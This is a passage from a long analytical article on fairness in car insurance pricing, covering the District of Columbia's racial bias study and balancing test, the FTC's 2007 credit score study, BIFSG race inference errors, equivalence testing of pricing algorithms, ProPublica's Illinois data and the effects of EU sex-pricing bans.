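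This is a strong answer to the charge that insurers overcharge Black drivers as a group relative to their costs, but a weaker defense of the prices themselves. NAMIC's later letter, *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026), says that an unfair outcome "occurs when rate diverges from risk", whatever group the policyholder belongs to. Loss ratios of 0.36 and 0.60 suggest that rates in the District diverged from risk, at white drivers' expense. Group averages also don't show that any particular factor is justified. An insurer could undercharge Black drivers overall and still use a factor that overcharges some of them because it reveals their race.

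The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, emphasized the premiums in its press release *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024). It called insurers' pricing algorithms "broken" and said companies should not charge people more because of their socioeconomic status, especially for insurance that the law requires. The release doesn't mention that Black drivers' losses were 2.38 times as high. The group had addressed that figure a few months earlier in its *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), which asked DISB to investigate the causes and suggested that poorly maintained roads in Black neighborhoods might be one of them.

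Bad roads may plausibly raise Black drivers' claims, and DISB offers other possible explanations. Wealthier drivers can pay for a small repair without filing a claim, and they are more likely to park off the street. None of these explanations involves how people drive. But if bad roads do raise Black drivers' claims, the insurers' costs are real, and consumer groups would have to argue from past injustice or solidarity rather than claim that the prices are inaccurate.

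DISB sees "no evidence" that Black or Hispanic people drive less safely than others, although in its data they have more at-fault accidents and higher claims. It can fairly say that claims don't measure driving skill, but insurers also have to pay for stolen cars and pothole damage, so a group can cost more to insure without driving any worse. In its letter, the Academy asked DISB to define "harm", since a higher average premium is not in itself harm in either a legal or an actuarial sense.

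### The search for causes and the balancing test

DISB has since planned a second study, this time of the claims. DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* describes a request to the District's ten largest car insurers for data from 2022 to 2024. DISB wants to know whether Black and white drivers' claims differ in number, size, type of cover and time of day, among other things. It also plans to compare claims with the city's records of potholes, street lighting, road width and speed cameras. (The document describes the 2.38 figure as a difference that remained after controlling for driver and vehicle characteristics. In the original report it is a simple ratio of averages.)

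This could settle some of the argument about roads if DISB collects the right records. In the American Academy of Actuaries' reading (*Data Call*, 2026), the request covers only policies with claims. If that is right, DISB could compare the size of Black and white drivers' claims but not how often each group makes them, because it wouldn't know how many drivers had no claims.

In January 2026 DISB also proposed a version of the balancing test. Legal Aid DC (2026), which represents low-income residents, describes it as one of three "sieves" for deciding which factors insurers may use. Of the other two, one admits factors with a rational explanation, and the other admits certain factors that insurers have long used. According to NAMIC, the balancing test divides a measure of how much a factor adds to the prediction of risk by a measure of how much of the racial gap it would explain. A high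 value is good because it means the factor predicts a lot and contributes little to the gap.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) objects that the two halves of the ratio aren't comparable, which makes the ratio hard to interpret and a threshold hard to set. In the portfolio, area captures 80% of the variance in drivers' expected costs and explains the whole $192 gap that remains when the insurer stops pricing by group. Dividing 80% by 100% gives 0.8, but that number doesn't indicate whether it should pass. The Academy would prefer that regulators use judgment to weigh the two measures. It also wants DISB to test every factor, including those that seem obviously related to risk, and to run the tests itself on industry-wide data.

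NAMIC's most useful objection is that the result may depend on the order in which DISB tests the factors. Credit scores and home ownership, for example, probably carry some of the same information. If DISB tests credit scores first, it attributes the effect of that shared information to them, both in predicting claims and in explaining the gap, and measures only what home ownership adds. Reversing the order could change which factor passes. NAMIC also complains that the proposal doesn't define the gap, the controls or the method for inferring race, so an insurer couldn't reproduce the result.

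Legal Aid DC supports a balancing test but thinks the screening steps exempt too many factors. It argues that long use is a poor reason to exempt a factor, because redlining also had a long history and generated plenty of data. It wants insurers to show that each factor has a substantial, measurable relationship to losses and that no less discriminatory alternative would predict them comparably well. It also wants the insurance code to include protections against the use of location, credit information, education, immigration status and whether someone owns or rents a home. Legal Aid DC and the actuaries agree that familiar factors should face the same scrutiny as new ones.

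### Credit scores and the 2007 federal study

Credit is the missing factor that both DISB and the Consumer Federation mention most. US car insurers began using credit-based insurance scores in the mid-1990s. The scores summarize a person's record of late payments, debts and applications for credit. Insurers use them to predict claims, not whether customers will pay their premiums. In 2003 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out whether the scores worked, how they affected minorities and whether they acted as a proxy for race.

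The FTC obtained policy records for 2000 and 2001 from five companies that together had 27% of the US car insurance market, three of its commissioners said in a 2007 statement. The insurers had no data on race, so the FTC used information from the Social Security Administration, the Census Bureau and a firm that identified Hispanic surnames, according to Colodny Fass' account of a congressional hearing on the study, *U.S. House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations*.

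The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) found that the scores predicted both the number of claims and their total cost. White and Asian customers were spread fairly evenly across the range of scores. Black and Hispanic customers were heavily overrepresented among the lowest scores, which indicate the highest risk. Adding the scores to a model of claims therefore changed each group's average predicted cost:

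| Group | Change in predicted cost when the model uses scores | Same change, after controlling for race, ethnicity and income | Difference attributed to proxying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | +10.0% | +8.9% | 1.1 points |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% | 0.7 points |
| White | −1.6% | | |
| Asian | −4.9% | | |

The proxy effect is how much the scores' effect weakens when the model includes race. Area's effect weakened in the same way in the regression of the portfolio's claims. In that portfolio, area raises group b's average price 16% above the flat price, or 10% if the insurer uses only area's own effect, so proxying accounts for more than a third of the increase. In the FTC's data, proxying accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers.

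The FTC concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy for race. It also found that scores predicted claims within each minority group, which they could not do if they only indicated group membership. Some other rating factors, such as how long a customer had been with the company, had proxy effects of similar relative size. Lindholm and colleagues later found a similar result for ethnicity in their insurer's data, where removing the proxy effect left most of the difference between groups.

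The proxy effect was small, but the scores still raised Black customers' predicted costs by 10%, and nearly all of that increase remained after the correction. The FTC thought the evidence was insufficient to judge any of the several explanations proposed for why the scores predicted claims. It had controlled for the income of the customer's neighborhood, not the customer's own income, so the scores could still have been a proxy for individual wealth. If people with little money file claims for damage that richer people pay for themselves, a low score would predict more claims without indicating more dangerous driving.

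Congress had also asked whether a different score could predict claims equally well while narrowing the differences between groups. The FTC built one model that controlled for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, another that used only the records of white customers, and a third that gave less weight to the credit variables on which the groups differed most. None of them both predicted risk effectively and reduced the differences. This fits the small proxy effect, because removing that effect would do little to narrow a gap that mostly has other sources. The FTC said such a model might still exist, though it thought none was readily available. Because the FTC used the data and methods of 2007, an insurer with a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives today couldn't rely on this result alone.

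The commissioners approved the report by four votes to one. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented and doubted the "reliability of any conclusions the report might draw", according to PropertyCasualty360's *An FTC Member Rejects Its Credit Scoring Report* (2007). Jon Leibowitz voted for it but noted in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) that most of the data came from insurers that had chosen to submit them. This is a weakness because insurers could have been more willing to take part if they expected their records to look good. The majority said it was confident in the quality of the process.

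Reactions to the FTC's study were similar to those in the District 17 years later. Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007) reported that an insurers' group took the study to show that using credit helps consumers. In a statement released by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its findings on race and emphasizing prediction instead. Both could point to accurate figures. The insurers' group had the better case on whether scores predict claims, and Wu had the better case on whether they make insurance more expensive for minorities.

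### What credit does to premiums now

The FTC reported predicted claims, while the Consumer Federation compared premiums for drivers who differ only in their credit. In data from fall 2020, drivers with clean records paid a national average of $470 a year if they had excellent credit, $701 if it was fair and $1,012 if it was poor. In the District the figures were $557, $854 and $1,306, so poor credit raised the premium by 134%. (The group's 2024 press release mistakenly gives this increase as 234%.) The group also cites a 2015 analysis by Consumer Reports, in which District drivers with poor credit and a clean record paid $2,957, while those with excellent credit and a conviction for driving while intoxicated paid $2,215.

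These comparisons are good evidence of how much a factor changes the price, because everything else stays the same. But they include no claims data, so they can't show whether people with poor credit cost 134% more to insure.

Credit could account for a good part of DISB's unexplained gap. The Consumer Federation reports that 21.3% of Black consumers have a credit score below 620, compared with 5.4% of white consumers. If drivers with scores below 620 paid $1,306 and everyone else paid $557, the difference of 15.9 percentage points would add about $119 to the gap between the groups' average premiums. This estimate is rough, because the shares may differ among the District's insured drivers and the calculation ignores everyone with fair credit. Even so, $119 is more than twice what all of DISB's controls explained.

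DISB might not accept credit as an explanation. An APCIA executive told Congress in November 2023 that the association had studies connecting credit scores with hard braking and hard acceleration, and others showing that the scores were not discriminatory. DISB replied that it believed the study in question hadn't looked at how credit scores affect premiums by race. It would allow hard braking itself as a factor, because the link to accidents is obvious, but an insurer that used a proxy for braking should have to pass a balancing test. An insurer with telematics could avoid that argument by measuring braking directly.

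## Whether the statistical tests can be trusted

The consultants in the District of Columbia's study didn't know any driver's race, so they inferred it from names and addresses with BIFSG, the method Colorado's draft would have required life insurers to use. Wrong guesses can make the gap between two groups look smaller or larger than it is. Even if race were recorded perfectly, the usual tests of whether a gap could be due to chance wouldn't suit prices that a computer calculates by a fixed rule.

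### How BIFSG infers race

BIFSG stands for Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. An analyst starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname, usually from census tables. The analyst then adjusts for how common the person's first name is in each group and for the share of each group that lives in the person's area. For surname s, first name f, area g and group r:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

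Suppose 40% of people with a driver's surname belong to group b, and the driver's first name is twice as common in group b as in group a. In the portfolio, 80% of group b and 20% of group a live in area 2. If the driver lives in area 2, the odds of belonging to group b are (0.4 × 2 × 0.8) to (0.6 × 1 × 0.2), or 16 to 3, which is a probability of 84%. For a driver with the same name in area 1, the probability is 25%. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely group would put these two drivers in different groups because of their addresses alone.

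The formula assumes that within each group, surnames, first names and addresses are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this is often untrue, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near one another. They tested BIFSG on 1.85 million licensed drivers in North Carolina's voter records, which include each voter's self-reported race. Of the people whom BIFSG labeled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black. They call this figure the method's accuracy for Black voters, but by their own counts, BIFSG correctly labeled only about 65% of the voters who reported being Black and labeled nearly a third of them white.

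### How wrong labels change a gap

Random errors in group labels make the price gap between groups look smaller. Under the portfolio's area prices, group a pays 504 dollars on average and group b pays 696. If an analyst mislabels a random 10% of each group, the averages become about 523 and 677, and the gap falls from 192 dollars to 154. Xin and colleagues show more generally that each labeled group's average is a weighted mix of the true groups' averages. If mislabeling moves equal numbers of people in both directions between any two groups, the mixing can't increase the overall spread between groups.

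But BIFSG's errors aren't random, because an address can affect both the label and the price. Suppose an analyst knows only where people live, and labels everyone in area 1 as group a and everyone in area 2 as group b. The labeled groups pay 440 and 760 dollars, so the gap appears to be 320 instead of 192. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. One race makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood, and the other makes up 70% of the poor one. The true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but labeling people by neighborhood makes it appear to be 100.

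The area labels also hide a difference in loss ratios, which are 0.87 for group a and 1.09 for group b. Average claims are 440 dollars in area 1 and 760 in area 2, so each group, as labeled by area, seems to pay exactly what it costs.

Both kinds of error appear in the North Carolina data. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. The standard driver has a clean record, good credit, a 2017 Honda Accord and minimum liability cover. The table shows how much more each group pays than white voters. For the middle column, they replaced each voter's premium with an average for the voter's reported race, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

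| Group | Gap by reported race ($ a month) | Gap expected from mixing alone ($) | Gap by BIFSG label ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the Black–white gap by about a third. Instead, BIFSG made it 29% too large. The gap was still about 30% too large after the researchers controlled for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. They also found that mislabeling was worse in ZIP codes whose racial makeup differed most from the state's, and that the errors remained correlated with premiums after they controlled for this.

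An overstatement of 29% would make a true gap of 4% look like 5.2%, enough to cross the 5% threshold in Colorado's draft. However, the North Carolina premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, so address affects them more than it affects most real customers' prices, which also depend on records and credit. The District doesn't let car insurers price by territory. BIFSG may therefore have exaggerated the District's racial gap less, or even understated it, and the North Carolina results can't be used to correct the District's estimate.

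### Why a larger sample may not help

An analyst can avoid labels by using the probabilities directly, counting each driver in area 1 as 0.8 of a group a driver and 0.2 of a group b driver. Chen and colleagues proposed this method, and for the portfolio's area prices it gives exactly the right averages, 504 and 696 dollars. It works because everyone in the same area pays the same price, whatever their group.

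If the insurer switches to best-estimate prices, which explicitly depend on group, the true averages become 440 and 760 dollars. The probability method still gives 504 and 696. It understates the gap because it assumes that drivers in the same area pay the same on average whatever their group. This insurer charges group b more within each area, which a regulator would particularly want to detect.

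*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that the available data usually fit many different gaps, whichever method is used. Suppose an auditor of the best-estimate prices knows every price in each area and each area's mix of groups, but not which driver belongs to which group. If group b drivers pay the highest prices in each area, as they actually do, the gap is 320 dollars. If they pay the lowest prices in each area, the averages are 520 and 680 dollars, a gap of 160. Gaps between 160 and 320 dollars also fit the data, and adding more drivers of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

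The auditor can find the exact gap if the proxies, such as names and addresses, perfectly predict either a person's group or the outcome. Otherwise the auditor has to make an assumption, for example that group makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same proxies. In an audit for discrimination, that assumption may be what is in dispute.

Kallus and colleagues applied their method to about 15,000 US mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The range of possible gaps in approval rates between each race and the rest included zero, so the data couldn't show which group the lenders had favored. In a second example, genetic data predicted race and drug doses much better. This narrowed the range enough to show that a dosing algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one.

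Names predict race better than county does, so BIFSG should give a narrower range than the one in the mortgage example. Regulators could ask insurers to report that range as well as a single estimate. Better still, a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the test without giving the data to the insurer, as Xin and colleagues suggest.

### Standard errors when the price isn't random

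Even an auditor with accurate records of race needs a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Fei Huang and Giles Hooker, who also worked on the North Carolina study, show that the usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for pricing algorithms.

That formula treats each price as the audit model's prediction plus random noise, with the same spread for everyone. This is a reasonable starting point for claims, since two identical drivers can have very different claims in the same year. But a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same profile, so the audit model's errors come from differences between that simple model and the insurer's own formula. For example, if the insurer multiplies its rating factors and the auditor adds them, the errors may be largest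 in areas with high premiums, where one group may be more likely to live.

Huang and Hooker therefore estimate the uncertainty from each profile's own misfit, with a formula known as the sandwich estimator:

Cov(β̂) = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here xᵢ lists the factors for profile i, X collects those lists for all profiles, and rᵢ is the difference between the actual price and the audit model's prediction. Huang and Hooker use a version that gives extra weight to rᵢ for unusual profiles. Economists have long used the sandwich estimator too, though for a different reason: their data have uneven noise. In an audit of 34 Illinois insurers, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 31% smaller than the ordinary ones to 78% larger.

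The proxy test has a further problem, because it compares a rating factor's coefficient in two regressions, one without race and one with it. Both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. The variance of the change is:

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′)

Suppose two coefficients each have a standard error of 10 dollars, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.99. An analyst who treats them as independent leaves out the covariance term and gets a standard error of about 14 dollars for the change from one to the other. The correct figure is 1.41 dollars. A 10-dollar change would look like chance to this analyst, even though it is about seven times the correct standard error.

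Huang and Hooker describe the independent version as standard practice. But under Colorado's draft, any change counted, so their correction would have made no difference.

### Making the insurer show that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap, so a small insurer can pass because it has too little data, as it could under Colorado's draft. Huang and Hooker instead use an equivalence test, a method from drug regulation for showing that two versions of a medicine work nearly the same way.

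The auditor sets a tolerance, then calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably consistent with the sample. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information".

Suppose the tolerance is 20 dollars. If an audit estimates a gap of 10 dollars, plus or minus 5, an ordinary test finds a significant difference, but the insurer passes the equivalence test. If the estimate is 10 dollars, plus or minus 30, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, and the equivalence test is correctly inconclusive because there isn't enough information. The equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which is sensible because the insurer controls the algorithm and can usually supply more data. Huang and Hooker also want auditors to fix the tolerance, the allowed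 factors and the sample before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose them to get a convenient answer.

The test doesn't determine how large the tolerance should be. Huang and Hooker require the gap between the groups' prices to be within 5% of the average premium and the ratio of those prices to be between 0.80 and 1.25. The 5% figure comes from Colorado's 2023 draft. They also attribute the 0.80 figure to Colorado, but it isn't in the draft, and elsewhere they correctly trace it to employment discrimination law. A gap within the 5% limit keeps the ratio well inside its range, so the ratio requirement will rarely change the result.

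### The Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker tried their methods on data ProPublica and Consumer Reports collected for a 2017 investigation. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes liability quotes for a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents or violations, and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In Illinois, the journalists compared quotes from 34 insurers with the average amount all insurers in the state paid per insured car in each zip code from 2012 to 2014. They found that 33 of the 34 charged at least 10% more in mostly minority zip codes than in white ones with similar losses.

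The reanalysis covers 923 zip codes, of which 104 are at least half nonwhite. In those 104, the teacher's average quote is $482, compared with $356 elsewhere. The quotes differ by 35.5%, while average losses differ by only 11.6%. Even if premiums rose in exact proportion to losses, a gap of about 21% would remain.

For each insurer, Huang and Hooker estimated the gap after controlling for losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers failed the test of conditional demographic parity. The teacher would pay between 9% and 43% more in a minority zip code, or $34 to $158 a year. The dollar figures are each insurer's percentage of the $370 average quote across all companies, so they don't show exactly how much more each company charged.

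The verdicts depend heavily on the tolerance. With the 0.80 to 1.25 range alone, 17 insurers would pass, nine would fail and eight would have insufficient information. A regulator who borrowed that range could pass an insurer with a 20% gap. Most drivers would probably consider an extra 20% serious, so the 5% limit seems the better choice here.

A single statewide figure can also mislead. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge the same price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, though its price for property damage cover can vary. ProPublica found that only eight of the insurers had gaps above 10% within the city. State Farm's prices in Chicago's minority zip codes were about the same as in similarly risky white ones, but Huang and Hooker estimate a statewide gap of about 25% for State Farm. They allow for a different price level in Chicago but assume that the percentage gap between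 minority and white zip codes is the same inside and outside the city.

The proxy test produced more dramatic results. Huang and Hooker checked whether the link between losses and premiums changed when they added an indicator for minority zip codes. If they treated the two regressions as independent, none of the 34 changes was statistically significant. With the corrected formula, all 34 were. (In two places the paper gives 17 as the number that the correction reclassified, but its full results support the 34 it gives elsewhere.)

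Sixteen insurers also had a change of more than 10%, and the paper flags them as "proxy discriminators". Huang and Hooker chose the 10% threshold themselves. At 12% the test would flag six insurers, and at 5% it would flag all 34.

### Why a significant change may not reveal a proxy

The correction better measures whether the coefficient changed, but the auditor still has to explain the change. The portfolio's area price passed this kind of test despite its 120-dollar proxy effect. An insurer with no proxy effect can also fail if the auditor leaves out one of its rating factors.

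Suppose an insurer charges 200 dollars more in area 2 and 100 dollars more for parking on the street, and both charges match the extra claims in each group. In both areas, 20% of group a and 70% of group b park on the street. An auditor who knows area but not parking would find that area 2 adds 230 dollars to the price, because more people there park on the street. When the auditor controls for group, the figure falls 13%, to 200 dollars. The test would flag area as a proxy for group, although the insurer charges everyone the correct amount for area and parking.

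The Illinois audit leaves out far more than parking, and its model explains only about 44% of the variation in an insurer's quotes on average. The factor it tests is the state's average loss figure, not one from any company's rating plan. The data also include 923 of the 1,413 Illinois zip codes for which ProPublica had quotes, so they are closer to a full count of the state than to a random sample. It isn't clear what statistical significance means for such data, and the size of the change is more informative than its significance.

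This evidence doesn't justify calling 16 companies proxy discriminators. Huang and Hooker present the data as an illustration of their method and acknowledge most of the data's limits, including the use of area averages and old loss figures. The evidence for a price gap is stronger because it doesn't depend on explaining why a coefficient changed, but it does depend on whether the loss figures fairly measure the teacher's risk.

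### The industry's objection to the data

James Lynch, then chief actuary of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, argued that the test in ProPublica's auto insurance study can't be trusted. It compares the losses of all drivers in a zip code with the premium for one driver, which Lynch (2017), in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, called a basic actuarial mistake. In Lynch's example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. Everyone in one zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a second, mostly minority zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that charges a high-mileage driver $200 in both places is pricing correctly, but that premium equals the average losses in the first zip code and is twice the average losses in the second.

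The objection is logically sound, and Huang and Hooker's corrections don't address it. But it can explain the Illinois results only if drivers in minority zip codes cost insurers less than other drivers for reasons unrelated to location. Lynch offers a plausible reason in a separate complaint about policy limits. If people in those zip codes buy less cover, insurers pay out less for the same accident, and the loss figures understate the risk of insuring a teacher with higher limits. ProPublica had loss data adjusted for policy limits only in California.

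If drivers in minority zip codes instead have worse records or lower credit scores on average, their zip codes' losses would overstate the risk of a teacher with a clean record and excellent credit, and the higher premium would be even harder to justify. So Lynch's example shows that the comparison could be wrong, but not that it exaggerates the gap.

ProPublica got similar results when it repeated the analysis for 44 driver profiles, although it used the same losses each time. For one company, a Nationwide subsidiary in California, it could use the insurer's own losses, and the gap rose from 14% to 21%. This is evidence against the objection, but it comes from a single company in another state.

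Insurance Journal (2017) reported that regulators in California and Illinois also criticized the investigation. ProPublica and Consumer Reports said that the industry's criticism contained errors (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017).

Four years later, *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) presented figures from the trade association APCIA as showing no sign of overcharging. The figures, which appear to be loss ratios, were 55.0% for minority neighborhoods and 53.8% for others in Chicago, and 57.2% and 58.5% in the rest of Illinois. If they are loss ratios, they compare all drivers' claims with all drivers' premiums, which avoids the mismatch in ProPublica's study. But an average for a whole neighborhood could look fair even if insurers overcharged its safest drivers and undercharged others, so ProPublica's figures and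 APCIA's could both be right.

To find out, a regulator would need each insurer's claims and premiums for similar drivers in different zip codes. ProPublica asked all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for losses by zip code, which are much less detailed, and only four states supplied them.

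## Who gains and who pays when a fairness rule is imposed

Insurers often argue that fairness rules hurt the people lawmakers want to help. Before the EU banned pricing by sex, the Association of British Insurers (ABI, 2010) warned that the costs of a ban could be significant and "would ultimately be borne by consumers". One common explanation is adverse selection. If a rule drives low-risk customers away, insurers have to raise prices for everyone who stays, including the group the rule was supposed to protect.

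### Transfers in the portfolio

A fairness rule moves money between customers even if nobody leaves. The table shows, in dollars, how much more or less than their expected cost the portfolio's drivers pay under each price.

| Price | Group a, area 1 (400 drivers) | Group a, area 2 (100) | Group b, area 1 (100) | Group b, area 2 (400) | Total transfer from a to b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
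| Unawareness | +40 | +160 | −160 | −40 | 32,000 |
| Discrimination-free | +100 | +100 | −100 | −100 | 50,000 |
| Flat | +200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 80,000 |

Drivers are more likely to compare a new price with their old one than with their expected cost. If the insurer moves from the unawareness price to the flat price, group b pays less in total, but a fifth of its drivers pay more. The 400 in area 2 each save $160, while the 100 in area 1 each pay $160 more.

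### When low-risk customers leave

If insurance is voluntary and drivers will pay up to 30% above their expected cost, only the flat price causes anyone to drop coverage. The 400 group a drivers in area 1 leave, and the price has to rise to about $733 to cover the costs of those who remain. Group b's total gain then falls from $80,000 to about $13,300. Its members in area 2 still save $67 each, but those in area 1 now pay $133 more than their expected cost.

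If drivers will pay only 20% extra, even a simple ban on pricing by group leads the 100 group a drivers in area 2 to refuse the $760 price. Each remaining driver there costs the insurer $800, so the insurer raises the price to $800, and the ban no longer saves group b's drivers in the area any money.

This mechanism is much weaker when the law requires cover and applies the same rule to every insurer, so the transfers stay close to those in the table. Even then, insurers can try to avoid customers they have to undercharge. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes how health insurers may do this through selective advertising or by providing too little of the care that sick people want.

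Low-risk customers may also stay when they are free to leave. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) cites economists who think the risk of their leaving is exaggerated, or that the opposite pattern, in which low-risk people buy more insurance, is equally likely. Cautious people, for example, may both drive carefully and buy plenty of insurance.

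Predictions of coverage depend heavily on how readily people leave. *Can premium differentiation counteract adverse selection in the Dutch supplementary health insurance* simulates voluntary cover over 25 years. When customers who expected to lose money on their policies had a 5% chance of opting out, a single price left 75% of people insured, compared with 80% when prices varied by age and sex. With a 10% chance, the figures were 50% and 72%.

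The clearest real example of an insurance market collapsing is still Washington State's health insurance market in the 1990s. It is a poor guide to car insurance, because drivers can't wait until after an accident to buy cover for it.

### What happened after the EU's ban

Aseervatham and colleagues used a German car insurer's 2011 prices to project the effects of the ban on pricing by sex that followed the Test-Achats ruling. For compulsory liability cover, men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. Between 26 and 65, men and women paid roughly the same, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. An insurer that dropped sex from its formula would therefore raise prices for young women and lower them for young men and older women.

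The British government likewise forecast that young women's car premiums could rise by up to 25% and men's could fall by 10%. Early prices partly fit these forecasts. In January 2013, just after the ban took effect, the comparison site Uswitch (2013) warned of a 50% rise for young women who had just passed their driving test. The average premium in its comparison had risen 8%, from £488 to £529, though premiums fell by 5% for people aged 51 to 60 and by 4% for those over 70. These are one company's raw figures, so they don't isolate the ban's effect from other changes in the market.

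Men still paid more than women after the ban. Insurance Post's *Men paying more than women for car insurance despite EU gender directive* put the gap at £101 at the end of 2016, and lovemoney's *EU Gender Directive* (2017) reported about £170, or 27%, using data from another comparison site. The ban didn't require equal averages, though lovemoney took the gap to mean that the law had done little to equalize premiums. In the German data, men's cars averaged 84 kilowatts of engine power and women's 68, so an insurer that charges for engine power will charge men more on average. Some of that charge may be a proxy effect, which the German researchers expected to be small for most ages and largest for young women.

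The ban may also have raised the overall price level. Aseervatham and colleagues cite work by the consultancy Oxera on Belgium and the Netherlands, which had already banned pricing by sex in car insurance. Oxera found that the new unisex premiums were higher than the weighted average of the old premiums for men and women. It suggested that insurers were recovering the cost of changing their systems, or adding a margin because they didn't know which customers they would attract. If so, some of the extra money customers paid went to insurers instead of lowering other customers' premiums.

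Such costs may not last. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), a review of the British ban, found that premiums had stabilized and that insurers reported no significant ongoing costs. But the review called the data "scarce", relied mainly on interviews with the industry, and couldn't isolate the ban's effect, partly because telematics had spread at the same time. The Irish parliament heard that the exact effect on premiums there was also hard to determine (Oireachtas, 2014).

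The best test of how customers responded to the ban on pricing by sex comes from German annuities, which pay a regular income in retirement. Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, studied 18,764 contracts that one insurer sold between 2011 and 2014. Some were state-subsidized Riester pensions, which had been required to charge men and women the same since 2006. The ban didn't change their prices, so they served as a control group.

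Buyers made two choices that the ban should have affected in opposite ways:

- They chose how risky a fund to invest in, and the insurer guaranteed a minimum income if the fund did badly. The guarantee had cost women more because they live longer. The ban made it cheaper for women and dearer for men, so women should have chosen riskier funds and men safer ones.
- They chose how long payments would continue to their heirs if they died early. This had cost women less, so women should have shortened the period and men lengthened it.

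In fact, both sexes chose safer funds and shorter periods. Jaspersen and colleagues concluded that the ban had made these annuities less beneficial to customers, but not through the adverse selection that theory predicts. They suspected that publicity about the ban had put people off, but couldn't test this. They also had no data on people who chose not to buy an annuity, so they couldn't rule out that the ban drove some customers away.

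### Evidence from American bans

The evidence on American bans is more limited. Aseervatham and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s, one by an insurance industry research council, in which car premiums rose after Montana and Michigan stopped insurers from pricing by sex. The timing alone doesn't show that the bans caused the increases.

The FTC's 2007 study provides a rough projection of how banning credit scores would affect premiums. If a ban simply reversed the changes that scores made to each group's predicted costs, average premiums would fall by about 9% for Black customers and 4% for Hispanic customers, and rise by about 2% for white customers and 5% for Asian customers. Black customers with good credit would probably pay more, however. The projection does not account for changes in who buys insurance, and it is weaker evidence than a comparison of premiums and coverage before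 and after an actual ban.

Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department said that his office had wanted to ban credit scores but became more conflicted when insurers' claims data matched their premiums (Huang, 2026, *When algorithms set your premium*). He still objected that insurers could show that their models predicted claims but couldn't always give a sensible reason why.

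### What accuracy scores leave out

Many researchers measure the downside of a fairness rule by how much worse a model predicts claims, which can make large price changes look trivial. Suppose again that each accident costs $3,000 and nobody has more than one a year. The root mean squared error, a standard measure of the typical gap between price and actual claims, is about $1,187 for the best-estimate price and $1,200 for the flat price. Switching to the flat price changes the price by $200 for 800 of the 1,000 drivers, but it raises the error by only 1.1% because most of the error comes from luck, which no pricing model removes.

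Boonen and colleagues compared several models on two sets of French car insurance data, treating sex as the protected attribute. These are their results for 100,000 policies, using a machine-learning method called XGBoost:

| Model | Error against claims | Women's average price as a share of men's | Price change between similar customers (lower is better) | Women's price minus similar men's (median) |
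|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best-estimate | 459.1 | 74% | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Unawareness | 462.4 | 89% | 1,400 | +1.1 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.3 | 88% | 1,363 | +1.3 |
| Orthogonal | 465.8 | 95% | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Synthetic control | 462.9 | 89% | 1,316 | +0.1 |
| Combined | 462.7 | 94% | 1,272 | −1.0 |

The orthogonal model removes the part of each rating factor that sex predicts. The synthetic control model adjusts each person's claims toward an estimate of what they would have been if the person were the other sex. Boonen and colleagues then combined the two models using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate models and keeps the best.

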